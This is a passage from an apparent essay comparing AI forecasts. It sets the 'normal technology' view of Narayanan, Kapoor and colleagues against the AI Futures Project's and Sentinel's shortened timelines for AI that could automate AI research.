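Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation of why AI can produce spectacular results but modest effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but are not treated as a separate species. They expected the largest economic effects to take decades because organisations change slowly.

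Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more positive about the technology in their sequel, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. Many AI chief executives, they write, take only the potential seriously and assume that superintelligence will remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics share that assumption. Others treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

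Kapoor and colleagues want people to take seriously both AI's potential and the obstacles to realising it. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast may say that AI will soon cure most diseases, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. They agree with the sceptic, but think the next step is to ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. Their call to reform institutions therefore sometimes leads them to recommend using more AI.

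The Swedish mammography trial and the gap between coding activity and releases both fit their account well. The account is also hard to prove wrong, because the "decades" it describes have not passed and almost any advance in what AI can do is consistent with it as long as the effects arrive slowly. A sudden jump in output across a whole economy would be strong evidence against it, but nobody has seen one.

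Their view is most open to challenge in AI research itself, because a company can automate its own laboratory without many outsiders having to change their habits. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and have begun to test it. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. In their first trial, they report, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that leading AI agents wrote. The result is early, and they plan to repeat the test with better models.

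Other forecasters drew very different conclusions from the same year. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) reports that another group, Sentinel, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

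The update rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. A year before the update, the same group had pushed its dates back. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, gives a more general reason for short timelines in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Marcus and Kapoor's group also expect AI to do best where a computer can check the answer, but they dispute how much of AI research can be checked that way. The AI Futures Project's main forecast comes due at the end of 2027, on the same day as Marcus's bet with Brundage.
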